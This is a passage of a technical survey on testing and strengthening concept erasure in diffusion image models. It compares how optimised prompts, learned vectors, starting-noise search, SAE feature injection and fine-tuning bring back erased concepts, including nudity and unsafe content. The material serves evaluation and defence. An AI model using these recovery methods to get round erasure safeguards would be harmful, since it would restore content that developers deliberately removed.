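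However, this probe gives the model more help than the others do, because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and pushes the image towards it at every step. The classifier could also push the image towards patterns that a classifier recognises but a person doesn't. Gradient ascent's 4.1% is reassuring here too, since the guidance evidently can't produce an object without some help from the model.

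The results for UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance, and Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work this way. Only gradient ascent comes close to destruction, but it also greatly degrades the model's ability to generate other concepts. The remaining methods don't fit clearly into either group. All the results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the 13 concepts tested include no actions or abstract ideas such as violence.

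### Searching for the starting noise

A tester can change the starting noise instead of the text, looking for noise that leads to the erased concept. Testers usually find this noise by running the denoising process backwards from a real picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting noise from which erased models generated high-quality images of the erased concepts. In one *M-ErasureBench* (2025) setting, where the tester had full access to the model, starting noise found this way and an empty prompt brought erased concepts back in over 90% of images.

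These high rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The starting noise for a 512×512 image has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, so it can carry a lot of information about the picture it came from. A model might reproduce a particular photograph of a church this way without being able to generate churches in general. *TINA+* (2026) warns that an unconstrained search can find spurious routes to a concept. A useful control is to repeat the search with pictures of something the original model could not generate. If the search works just as well on those pictures, the test shows little about what the erased model retains.

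### An order for the tests

Every test needs three comparisons: the original model, a concept that the edit should have kept, and a concept that the original model couldn't draw. The third shows how much the test can create by itself. An erasure passes if the erased concept scores close to the one the original model couldn't draw and the kept concept still scores well.

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because many edits will fail one of them:

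1. **Ordinary prompts.** Name the concept, using many random seeds and both fixed and random samplers. A pass means that the edit suppresses the concept under those prompts and samplers. Indirect descriptions, which often bring a concept back, belong here too.
2. **Extra noise.** This requires only more images. A pass means that suppression doesn't depend on the usual sampling settings.
3. **Half-finished images.** Try both five and ten steps from the original model, since STEREO looked much better after five. A pass means that the edited model doesn't complete the concept even when its layout is already there.
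4. **Masked pictures.** Judge only the filled area. A pass means that the surroundings of an object don't lead the model to restore it, which is especially relevant if the product offers inpainting.
5. **Optimised prompts.** A pass means that one particular attack failed within its budget. For an online service that accepts only text, this and the ordinary prompts are the most important tests.
6. **A learned vector.** Anyone publishing the weights should run this one, because users will be able to supply vectors of their own. A pass means that this search found no single vector that brings the concept back.
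7. **Classifier guidance, with and without extra noise.** This takes the most preparation, because each concept needs its own classifier. A pass means that the model doesn't produce the concept even under a direct push towards it at every step.

Passing all seven tests is good evidence that an edit destroyed the concept, but to claim removal, researchers also have to show that the concept stays gone when the model itself is changed. This requires testing the model's activations, as in the sparse autoencoder audit in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), and trying to train the concept back in.

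## Testing an erased model's activations and weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its activations during generation or train it further. Erased concepts often return under both kinds of test, but it is harder to tell whether the model had kept the concept or the test supplied it.

### How SAE-Audit works

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, from November 2026, introduces SAE-Audit, a test that finds features whose response to a concept weakened after erasure and adds them back during generation. It requires both the original model and the edited one. For cats, it works as follows:

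1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the animal, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. Keep a pair only if the original model draws the cat when asked, draws none for the dog prompt, and the edited model no longer draws the cat.
2. Out of 38 places in the U-Net, pick the three where the original model's activations differ most between the two prompts.
3. Train an SAE at each place on activations from the original model only. Passing both models' activations through the same SAE makes their features comparable.
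4. At each place, select ten features that distinguish cats from dogs in the original model but do so less in the edited one.
5. Give the edited model cat prompts set in a new kind of scene, and add the selected features at every step and every image position. The weights, prompts and starting noise stay the same.

The score for choosing features is

score = A · (1 − R)

A is the average difference in a feature's strength between cat and dog prompts, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. R is the share of the difference that remains after erasure, from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature is on average 2 units stronger for cats in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A is 4. If the difference shrinks to 0.4 after erasure, R is 0.2 and the score is 3.2. If the difference stays at 2, R is 1 and the score is 0.

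Leaving aside a rescaling step, the edit to each activation h is

h′ = h + α · Σᵢ δᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, δᵢ is its average difference in the original model, and α is the strength. The researchers tried seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 on one set of scenes and used the best strength on another set. For the control, they shuffled the same δ values, assigned them to randomly chosen features, and used the same α. The control matters because any large disturbance might change what the model draws.

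A concept counted as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones in a statistical test and a detector found the concept in at least 20 percentage points more of the images.

### What the audit recovered

The researchers combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gave 78 pairs. Of these, 67 had enough suitable images to test, and 40 met the criterion. Recovery was more common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 pairs) than for styles and copyrighted content (14 of 39). The table shows how often the detector found the concept after the researchers added the selected features. When they added random features instead, it found these concepts in at most 6% of images.

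| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

The total of 40 is optimistic. The researchers ranked places in the U-Net in two ways and counted a pair as recovered if either ranking succeeded. The first ranking recovered 22 pairs and the second recovered 37. For many of the audits with the second ranking, they used test scenes whose results they had already seen. Earlier test results had also influenced how they computed the added direction. They therefore call all of these results exploratory.

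A detector can also respond to only part of a concept. The test prompts for bicycles asked for a person with a bicycle, and the original and erased models drew the person in 99–100% of images. With one ranking, adding the bicycle features filled the picture with repeated bicycle frames, and only 1% of images still showed a person. Every bicycle result in the table still counts as a recovery. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 passed a CLIP-based check of whether the scene was preserved.

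Many images that fell below the detector's threshold contained textures without the object. Some had cat fur but no cat, and others had Van Gogh's brushstrokes in place of the still life. The added direction is the same at every position, so it may restore a cat's surface texture but not the placement of its head and legs.

An audit that fails to recover a concept is weak evidence that the concept was removed. With one of its two rankings, the audit never recovered Van Gogh's style after ESD-x, but a vector trained on 25 reference images recovered it every time. The choice of ranking also changed the result for ESD-u, where the audit recovered no concepts with one ranking and five with the other.

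### Fresh scenes, human judges and FLUX

To get a cleaner result, the researchers rebuilt the audit for a model whose cat concept had been erased with UCE. They fixed every setting before generating 48 images in six new kinds of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of the 48 images with the selected features and in none with random features. This 14.6-point gain does not meet the audit's own criterion, and the detection rate is far below the 76% in the exploratory results.

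Part of the drop comes from a stricter test, since this time the researchers kept every image, including those where the original model had not drawn a detectable cat. The detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images. Three people who judged a sample of 20 images per condition recognised cats more often than the detector did. They saw one in 18 images from the original model, 12 with the selected features, 2 with random features and 1 from the erased model. The rest of the scene also matched the prompt in ten of the images with selected features, compared with one for the random features. The direction clearly brings back some cats after UCE, but the measured rate depends heavily on whether people or the detector judge the images.

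SAE-Audit chooses features that have weakened, but these may not be the best ones for bringing the concept back. With the same 48 prompts and seeds, and at equal strength, weakened features produced cats in 8 images, while features chosen with SAeUron's score produced cats in 21. A weakened feature is still a sign that the edit changed something.

The only test on a diffusion transformer was small. The researchers used a closed-form edit called Double Projections to erase English springers from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. The detector found the breed in 26 of 48 images from the original model, 6 from the erased model, 8 with random features and 11 with the selected ones. The average detector score was also slightly higher with the selected features than with random ones, but a difference of three images for one breed is weak evidence about FLUX in general.

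### Training the concept back in

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed the weights instead. They erased ten objects and five styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore each concept in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that trains a model on a few pictures of a subject. The second reversed ESD's objective, so that training pushed the model towards the concept rather than away from it. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

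| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

The averages include some odd cases. After erasure with UCE, golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth lowered this to 15%. Liu and Zhang report that recovery took less than seven minutes on one GPU, but they timed it on cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably in only 6.75% of images.

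Some style scores rose well above those of the original model. CLIP similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.226 for the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. Such a high value is unusual for CLIP, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, the model must have learned something from the training pictures, because restoring what ESD had removed would not raise the score above its original level.

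Reversed ESD uses no pictures and trains the model to match a target built from noise predictions. This would be better evidence that the model had kept the concept if the erased model made those predictions, but it is unclear which model did. Liu and Zhang describe them as signals within the erased model, but their formula doesn't mark them as coming from it. After ESD, the erased model's own response to "church" points away from churches, so strengthening that response should not bring churches back. Full recovery is easier to explain if the original model made the predictions, because the training would then have copied the concept from a model that still had it.

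An attacker may not need to know beforehand which concepts to look for. In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing an edited model's weights with the original's can reveal within seconds which concepts were erased, and how many.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

Many people fine-tune downloaded models for their own purposes. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can accidentally restore an erased concept. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each edited model on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities.

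The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which a classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object. The objects were cars, ships and birds, erased together. SDD, EraseDiff and SHS are further methods that fine-tune the model.

| Method | Celebrities: after erasure | Celebrities: after fine-tuning | Objects: after erasure | Objects: after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
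| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

EraseDiff had suppressed the celebrities completely, but after fine-tuning they appeared in more than two-thirds of the images. The results for SalUn on objects mean little, because it had barely suppressed them before fine-tuning. Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities, in 10% of images for ESD and 36.7% for EraseDiff, up from none. In a test of MACE with ten erased celebrities, some returned after just 20 training steps.

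An erased concept can also return when the prompt doesn't include it. After fine-tuning, some models generated a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this problem with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of their object tests.

UCE was by far the most stable method, which is surprising because learned vectors and DreamBooth both brought objects back after a UCE edit. A UCE edit can evidently withstand training on other concepts but still fail against an input aimed at the erased one. General damage to the model, like that in Li and colleagues' celebrity test, may partly explain UCE's stability here, though Suriyakumar and colleagues write that they chose settings that kept the models useful.

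Other researchers have found the same effect. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, erased Van Gogh's style with SalUn, then restored it by training the model on images in other styles. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a study in which training on arbitrary concepts restored erased ones for every erasure method it examined. Anyone who publishes an edited model should therefore fine-tune a copy on ordinary data and repeat the tests, since some users will fine-tune the model within days.

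### Did the model remember the concept or learn it again?

An erased concept can reappear because the model retained it or because the test supplied it. Knowing what each test gave the model helps distinguish the two.

SAE-Audit gave the erased model a direction computed from the original model's response to cats. To test what the direction does by itself, the researchers added an early version of it to a model from which ESD-x had erased cats, then used 40 prompts that asked for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. The number of recognisable dogs fell from 32 to 20. The direction therefore strongly pushes the model towards drawing a cat, even when the prompt asks for a dog.

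However, a fixed vector that is identical at every position can't contain a picture of a cat sitting in a particular street. When people recognised a whole cat in the right scene, the model's own layers must have supplied the cat's shape and fitted it into the picture. This suggests that the edited model kept much of its ability to draw cats but lost the signal that normally triggers it. The evidence is weaker when the image shows only fur. The researchers leave open how much information about the concept remains after erasure.

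The celebrity results in "Unstable Unlearning" are the best evidence here that an erased model can retain information about the erased concept. The fine-tuning used pictures of other celebrities and none of the erased ones. Pictures of other actors don't show what Andrew Garfield looks like, so if his face returns, the information must have been in the model already. Recovery after DreamBooth is weaker evidence because DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the erased concept, so the recovery could be ordinary learning.

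Even those results don't show which part of the model retained the concept. CLIP's vector for a celebrity's name may already describe something of the person's appearance, though the denoiser would still have to be able to turn that description into a recognisable face. Results for objects are less clear than those for faces, because a collection of ordinary photographs can contain an erased object in the background, as when a set of truck pictures includes a few cars.

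### Models that never had the concept

The natural control is to run the same recovery test on a model that never learned the concept. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built a suitable model in *Opt-In Art* to test whether an image model needs to see paintings before it can imitate a painter. They trained a model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out pictures of art. When they inspected 10,000 of the remaining images, they found no paintings, though 71 contained other kinds of art or design, such as sculptures and logos. They also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained only on text, because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art.

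They then trained small adapters on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. The adapted model imitated the artists well. On a measure of style similarity it scored 0.34, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when the prompt named the artist. In a study with 42 people, participants preferred the adapted model's version of the style in 76.2% of their answers.

This result is a serious problem for any test that trains an erased model on examples. If about 20 paintings can teach a style to a model trained without any paintings, then restoring Van Gogh's style with 20 paintings doesn't show that the erased model had retained it. The result also limits what erasure can do for artists, because anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can teach the style to a model that lacks it.

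Ren and colleagues separated the models much better with StyleAligned, which needs no training and copies the style of a reference picture during generation without changing the weights. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. The method evidently depends on what a model has already learned about art. But it couldn't show whether an erased model retains Van Gogh's style in particular, because the model would still retain the styles of thousands of other painters. The right comparison would be a model trained on all kinds of art except his.

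In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) included a control of this sort for image classifiers. They made classifiers forget one class, such as birds, and used an SAE to restore it. For each picture, they compared the strengths of selected features in the original and edited models, then shifted the edited model's strengths in the direction of the original's by ten times the difference. If a feature was 1 in the original and 0 in the edited model, they set it to 10. Afterwards, most of the edited classifiers labelled birds correctly again.

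Jang and colleagues also tested a control, which they had retrained from a pretrained network using only the other nine classes. It recognised no birds on its own, but with the restored features it labelled 95.7% to 99.6% of them correctly, depending on the layer. They attribute this to the pretraining data, ImageNet-21K, which covers thousands of categories and probably taught the network what birds look like. That makes the control a poor example of a model that never had the concept. The test itself may also have produced the result, since it copies and amplifies information from the original model, and the paper reports no comparison with random features. Separating these explanations would require a control trained from scratch.

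One method in the same comparison, EU-K, resets some of the layers and retrains them. The classifier then labelled none of the birds correctly, whichever layer Jang and colleagues edited. This could mean that the information was gone or that the new layers no longer respond to the old features.

### Why speed is a poor measure

A relearning test can also record how quickly a concept comes back, on the theory that a model relearns something faster than it first learns it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this measure can mislead. They build a simple model whose output contains no information about the right answers but which can learn them in a single training step.

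They found a similar problem with two real language models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data from which its developers had removed hazardous biology. After the same further training on that subject, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the training questions and the filtered one 58.5%. When they rescaled some of the filtered model's weights before this training, in a way that affected how it learned but left all its outputs unchanged, it reached 69.3%. A gap in learning speed can therefore reflect the scale of a model's weights as well as the information they contain.

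Speed is still worth recording, but the control should have the same architecture and a similar training history. An unrelated model trained only on photographs differs from an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in too many other ways to serve as the control.

### Results that would tell them apart

Language-model researchers test whether a model still holds forgotten material by retraining it on some of that material and asking about the rest. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model forget a set of facts until it answered none of the questions correctly. They then trained it on 10% or 30% of the forgotten set and tested it on the rest, where accuracy rose above 60% in the worst case. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that an attack designed to expose hidden knowledge recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy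 for every unlearning method tested.

Researchers could do the same with images. After erasing a cartoon character, they could train the model on pictures of the character's face and then prompt it for a full-length view from behind. If the model draws the correct tail and markings, which the pictures didn't show, it probably retained them despite the erasure. For a painter, they could train the model on landscapes and then look for habits that appear only in the painter's portraits. The details must be impossible to guess from the training pictures, so a second view of a symmetrical logo wouldn't show that the model had retained anything.

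This test also needs a control model that was trained without the concept. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training on harmless data often makes an unlearned language model recover the forgotten material, but should not do so in a model retrained without that material. None of the diffusion experiments above includes such a control.

UnlearnCanvas offers a fairly cheap way to do it. Because its model learned the artificial styles through fine-tuning, a researcher could make one version with all 60 and another with 59. After erasing the extra style from the first version, the researcher would run the same recovery test on both, with the same pictures, number of steps and random seeds. There are three possible results:

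- **Only the erased model recovers the style.** The erased model had kept something that the control never had.
- **Both recover it equally well.** The test can teach the style by itself, so it gives no evidence that the erased model remembered anything.
- **Neither recovers it.** The test found nothing to recover, but a stronger one still might.

If the erased model and the control both produce the style but the erased model needs fewer pictures, that suggests the erased model retained the style, subject to the problem with speed. The evidence would be much stronger if the erased model also produced details of the style that the pictures didn't show. For a concept like nudity, building such a control requires training a large model from scratch on filtered data, so fine-tuning on unrelated data is the most practical substitute.

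These controls also suggest a reasonable standard for publishing a model. Restoring an erased concept should take as many examples and as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Requiring that the concept never return under any training would be unreasonable, because no edit can stop users from teaching a model something new. ESD and EraseDiff clearly fail this standard for celebrities, because the faces came back after training that included no pictures of them.

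## Why erased concepts come back and what makes removal last

An erased concept can come back because the edit blocked only some of the ways the model can generate it, because later training undid the edit, or because the network represents the concept so similarly to related concepts that removing it completely would remove them too. All three causes can apply to the same model, and fixing one may not fix the others.

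### Routes that the edit left open

In the two-dimensional UCE example, the edited matrix W = [[0, 0.75], [1, 0.25]] sends the vector for "horse", (1, 0), to the output for "cow", (0, 1). The old output for "horse" was (1, 0), and another input still produces it:

W · (−1/3, 4/3) = (0.75 × 4/3, −1/3 + 0.25 × 4/3) = (1, 0)

Anyone who can feed the model the vector (−1/3, 4/3) can make it generate the horse again. Any edit that leaves the matrix invertible can be bypassed this way, because an invertible matrix can produce every output from some input.

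In a real model, recovery is only approximate. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 32 key and value matrices in its cross-attention layers, and they all receive the same text vectors. A vector that restores the old output of one matrix will usually miss the old outputs of the others. The best an attacker can do is choose the vector v with the smallest total error:

Σₘ ‖Wₘv − Wₘ,old c‖²

Here m runs over the matrices and c is the vector for "horse". There may be no typed prompt that produces v, which helps explain why learned vectors brought objects back after a UCE edit far more often than optimised prompts did.

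Ordinary words can lead to an erased concept too. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang and colleagues collected words that often appear near the target in LAION captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for horses, and used them to write prompts that never name the target. Across five targets, the unedited model drew the target for 58.7% of these prompts, and a model edited with ESD still drew it for about 21%. Synonyms cause a similar problem. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and found that the model's noise predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic".

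A denoiser may also be able to draw the concept without any text. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tested this with a method that trains on pairs of pictures, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style and a realistic version of the same scene. The method adds noise to the painting and teaches the denoiser to predict the noise that would lead to the realistic version:

target = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · realistic version) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

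They then ran TINA+, a probe that uses no prompt and searches for starting noise that leads to the style. It succeeded in 76% of cases on the original model and in 66% when they had trained only the prompted prediction. Training only the unprompted prediction cut this to 2%, and training both cut it to zero. With both predictions trained, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases if they had changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, but in none if they had changed all the attention layers.

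These figures support the idea that editing the text route leaves much of the model's drawing ability in place, but they should be read with some caution. Part of the 66% may come from reconstructing particular pictures, as with other searches for starting noise. The same group also designed both TINA+ and VisualErase, and VisualErase trains on noisy pictures of the concept, which are close to what the probe uses.

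In fine-tuning experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues, erased concepts returned under the same prompts because the weights had changed, so inputs that bypass the erasure can't explain every recovery.

### Edits that later training undoes

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested object erasure by fine-tuning the edited models on about 40 generated pictures of things like trout, bees, roses and lobsters. Such pictures can hardly teach a model what a car looks like, yet the erased cars, ships and birds returned almost completely in models edited with ESD. Unsafe content also came back, even though the fine-tuning used only prompts rated harmless. The share of images that a classifier flagged rose from 54.7% to 84.0% for ESD and from 31.7% to 87.6% for EraseDiff.

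One possible reason erased concepts come back is that the edit leaves the weights close to the original ones, so a little further training can restore the old behaviour. Li and colleagues offer some support for this in the AEGIS paper, arguing that if the training target is badly chosen, erasing all of a concept would require moving the weights so far that other concepts suffer. Ordinary edits would then have to leave part of the concept in place to avoid that damage.

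UCE is strong evidence against this explanation. It changes only the key and value matrices, so its edits should be among the easiest to undo, but they were the most stable in the comparison. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters after UCE brought no celebrities back, and fine-tuning all the weights brought back very few. Letting ESD change every weight, rather than just the cross-attention layers, reduced recovery only slightly. These results suggest that the kind of edit matters more than its size.

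Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasures last because it maps a name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". ESD may instead teach the model a more general behavior, such as ignoring celebrity names, which training on a few pictures of other celebrities could reverse. That would fit their finding that recovery after ESD rose sharply with the number of erased concepts, which didn't happen with the other six methods.

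They also analysed a much simpler model, in which the denoiser is a single matrix W that predicts the noise as Wxₜ. The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and erasure sets the matrix's output in those directions to zero. Fine-tuning on other data then produces a gradient in C of at least

2√((1 − ᾱₜ) · s)

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the overlap between C and the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. The resulting change to the weights in C is at least

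2√((1 − ᾱₜ) · s) / (ᾱₜ · v + 1 − ᾱₜ)

where v is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along any direction in C. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.75 and s is only 0.04, so the gradient is at least 0.2. If v is 1, the weights change by at least 0.2, but if v is 0.1, they change by at least 0.62. A slight overlap can therefore cause a large change when the fine-tuning images hardly vary in the erased directions.

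This analysis explains less than it seems to. Because s is the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and C, it is zero if even one of those directions is at right angles to C, and both limits are then zero too. The weights in C can also change without the concept returning. For example, if the fine-tuning images don't vary in one erased direction, the best prediction is that everything there is noise. At ᾱₜ = 0.75, training then moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the sampler removes whatever appears in that direction, so the concept is still absent. Finally, the formulas don't include the distance between the edited and original weights, so they can't confirm the idea that small edits are the problem.

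Work on deleting single training pictures gives better evidence that a model can remain close to recovering what it has forgotten. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a face model forget 300 photographs one after another. By the end, the model trained with EraseDiff could again reproduce 53.89% of the photographs it had at first forgotten, although the researchers never reused them.

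Researchers tried to predict which deleted photographs would return by searching for a tiny change to each one that made it as easy as possible to denoise. The photographs whose loss fell most were more likely to come back. This measure was a moderate predictor for four deletion methods, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody has shown that it works for a whole concept such as horses.

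### Concepts that share activations

If a network draws horses and donkeys with nearly the same activations, an edit that reliably stops horses may have to disturb donkeys. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem:

damage ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

- **Damage** is the average distance by which the edit moves the model's activations when prompts ask for other concepts.
- **κ** is the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy, from 0 to 1.
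- **ε** is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target.
- **L** is the most that the probability of drawing the target can change when an activation moves by one unit.

For dogs, κ is about 0.89. With ε = 0.05 and the researchers' estimate of 0.174 for L, the damage is at least 0.89 × 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 4.9. For castles, κ is 0.27 and the damage is at least 1.5. For comparison, six methods that erased horses moved the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16.

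The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, prompts in the target's region produce the target. Afterwards they do so with probability ε at most, so the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. One unit of movement changes the probability by at most L, so the edit must have moved those activations by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region. Their prompts move too, which gives an average movement of at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

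If κ is above zero, perfect erasure and zero damage are therefore impossible together. But this conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold.

The minimum-displacement assumption requires the edit to move every activation in the target's region, including those from donkey prompts that fall inside it. An edit might avoid moving the donkey activations by using information from the text or other layers to tell horses from donkeys. Under the smoothness assumption, the edited model can stop drawing horses only if its activations change at the layer under study. An output filter violates this assumption because it can block every horse without changing any activations. The researchers tested smoothness by varying prompts in the unedited model, but the proof compares that model with the edited one.

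The activations are also averages over all image positions, so κ does not measure differences in where things appear. They come from one layer at one denoising step, and κ varies with the step. For castles, it is 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10. The ranking of concepts is more stable than the values.

A further assumption, found only in the appendix, is harder to accept. κ is a share of the horse region, but step 3 requires the share of prompts for all other concepts that land there. If a model can draw 1,000 other concepts and only seven overlap with horses, at most 0.7% of the prompts can land in the overlap, even though κ is 0.81. The theorem is therefore more believable for close neighbours than for everything else the model can draw.

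### What happened in 13 methods

Wang and colleagues then erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods. The table gives averages in percent for eight of the methods. Neighbour preservation compares how often a classifier recognises related concepts after the edit with how often it did before. SEOT and SAFREE change the text embedding during generation.

| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbour preservation |
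|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

STEREO suppressed 99.8% of named targets (98.5% when averaged across the five concepts) but scored only 18.0% on preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT scored 85.1% on preservation but still drew the target for 24.5% of indirect prompts. No method averaged both above 90% on suppression and above 80% on preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely tied to the target, came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%.

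Suppressing a concept clearly involves some trade-off with preserving its neighbours, but much of the damage was avoidable. CPE, a method that trains small add-on gates and tries to preserve other concepts, suppressed 99.6% of named targets and scored 71.9% on preserving neighbouring concepts. That preservation score is four times STEREO's at about the same level of suppression. Settings may also explain some of the differences between methods. For example, the researchers ran UCE without a list of concepts to preserve.

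For STEREO, neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, from 31.96% for castles to 27.60% for cats (κ = 0.77), 14.71% for horses, 13.75% for bears (κ = 0.82) and 1.81% for dogs. The trend was much weaker for five other targets. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0% for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (κ = 0.83).

The choice of neighbours makes the trade-off look worse than it is. The neighbours of "dog" are all dogs (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers), and those of "horse" include mares, stallions and foals. Someone who asks to erase dogs presumably wants labradors gone too, so STEREO's 1.81% is partly a success. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses. Donkeys, which an erasure of horses should preserve, cover 0.41 and zebras 0.30.

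Wang and colleagues also tested the formula directly by measuring how far STEREO moved the activations of neighbouring concepts. If STEREO operates exactly at the limit, every concept should give the same value of L. The five values fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035, but this close agreement depends on taking κ from a different layer than the movements. With κ from the same layer, the values of L run from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles.

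Measuring κ before an erasure is still useful as a warning. In the single-concept results, only SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles and ESD on snakes exceeded both 90% suppression and 80% preservation. Castles and snakes were the two targets with the lowest κ.

### Training against inputs that restore the concept

The most direct way to keep an erased concept from coming back is to look for inputs that still produce it and erase those as well. RECE does this with closed-form edits. After an edit like UCE's, it solves for the text vector that best restores the old outputs, then edits the matrices so that this vector no longer restores them. It can repeat the process.

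In the two-dimensional example, the matrix has to become [[0, 0], [1, 1]] to send both "horse" and the recovery vector (−1/3, 4/3) to the output for "cow". No input can then produce the old horse output, but "donkey", which should stay at (0.6, 0.8), moves to (0, 1.4). A real matrix has hundreds of dimensions and loses much less with each edit, though the loss is still considerable, as RECE's 56.1% on neighbours shows against UCE's 88.6%.

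AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. At each step it searches for a prompt c* that makes the edited model respond as the original did to the concept's name c:

c* = the prompt that minimises ‖new(c*) − old(c)‖²

As before, "new" and "old" are the noise predictions of the edited and original models. The method then erases c* instead of c. Wang and colleagues allowed 30 search steps for each of 1,000 training steps, so the method takes far more computation than ESD.

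STEREO searches for learned vectors that restore the concept, then suppresses the whole space they span. This makes it hard to find a new vector that restores the concept, but the space can include a lot besides the target. In the example, the vectors for "horse" and its recovery input span the entire plane, including "donkey".

Xiang and colleagues compared these methods on Van Gogh's style. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each probe brought the style back.

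| Method | Optimised prompt (UnlearnDiffAtk) | Learned vector | No text (TINA+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AdvUnlearn stopped almost all optimised prompts, the kind of input it trains against, but a learned vector restored the erased style in 44% of cases. STEREO resisted both kinds of attack but failed against one that used no text. The difference was even larger for Taylor Swift's face, where six attacks on STEREO that used prompts or learned vectors all failed, while the text-free attack TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases. VisualErase reduced TINA+'s success rate to 6%.

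VisualErase took less time than STEREO to erase Van Gogh's style, 14.2 minutes against 30.0 on one GPU. Its FID on everyday captions was 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0. Its main drawback is that it needs matched pictures, 1,000 pairs in this case. The main results measure only general image quality, so damage to neighbouring styles can go undetected.

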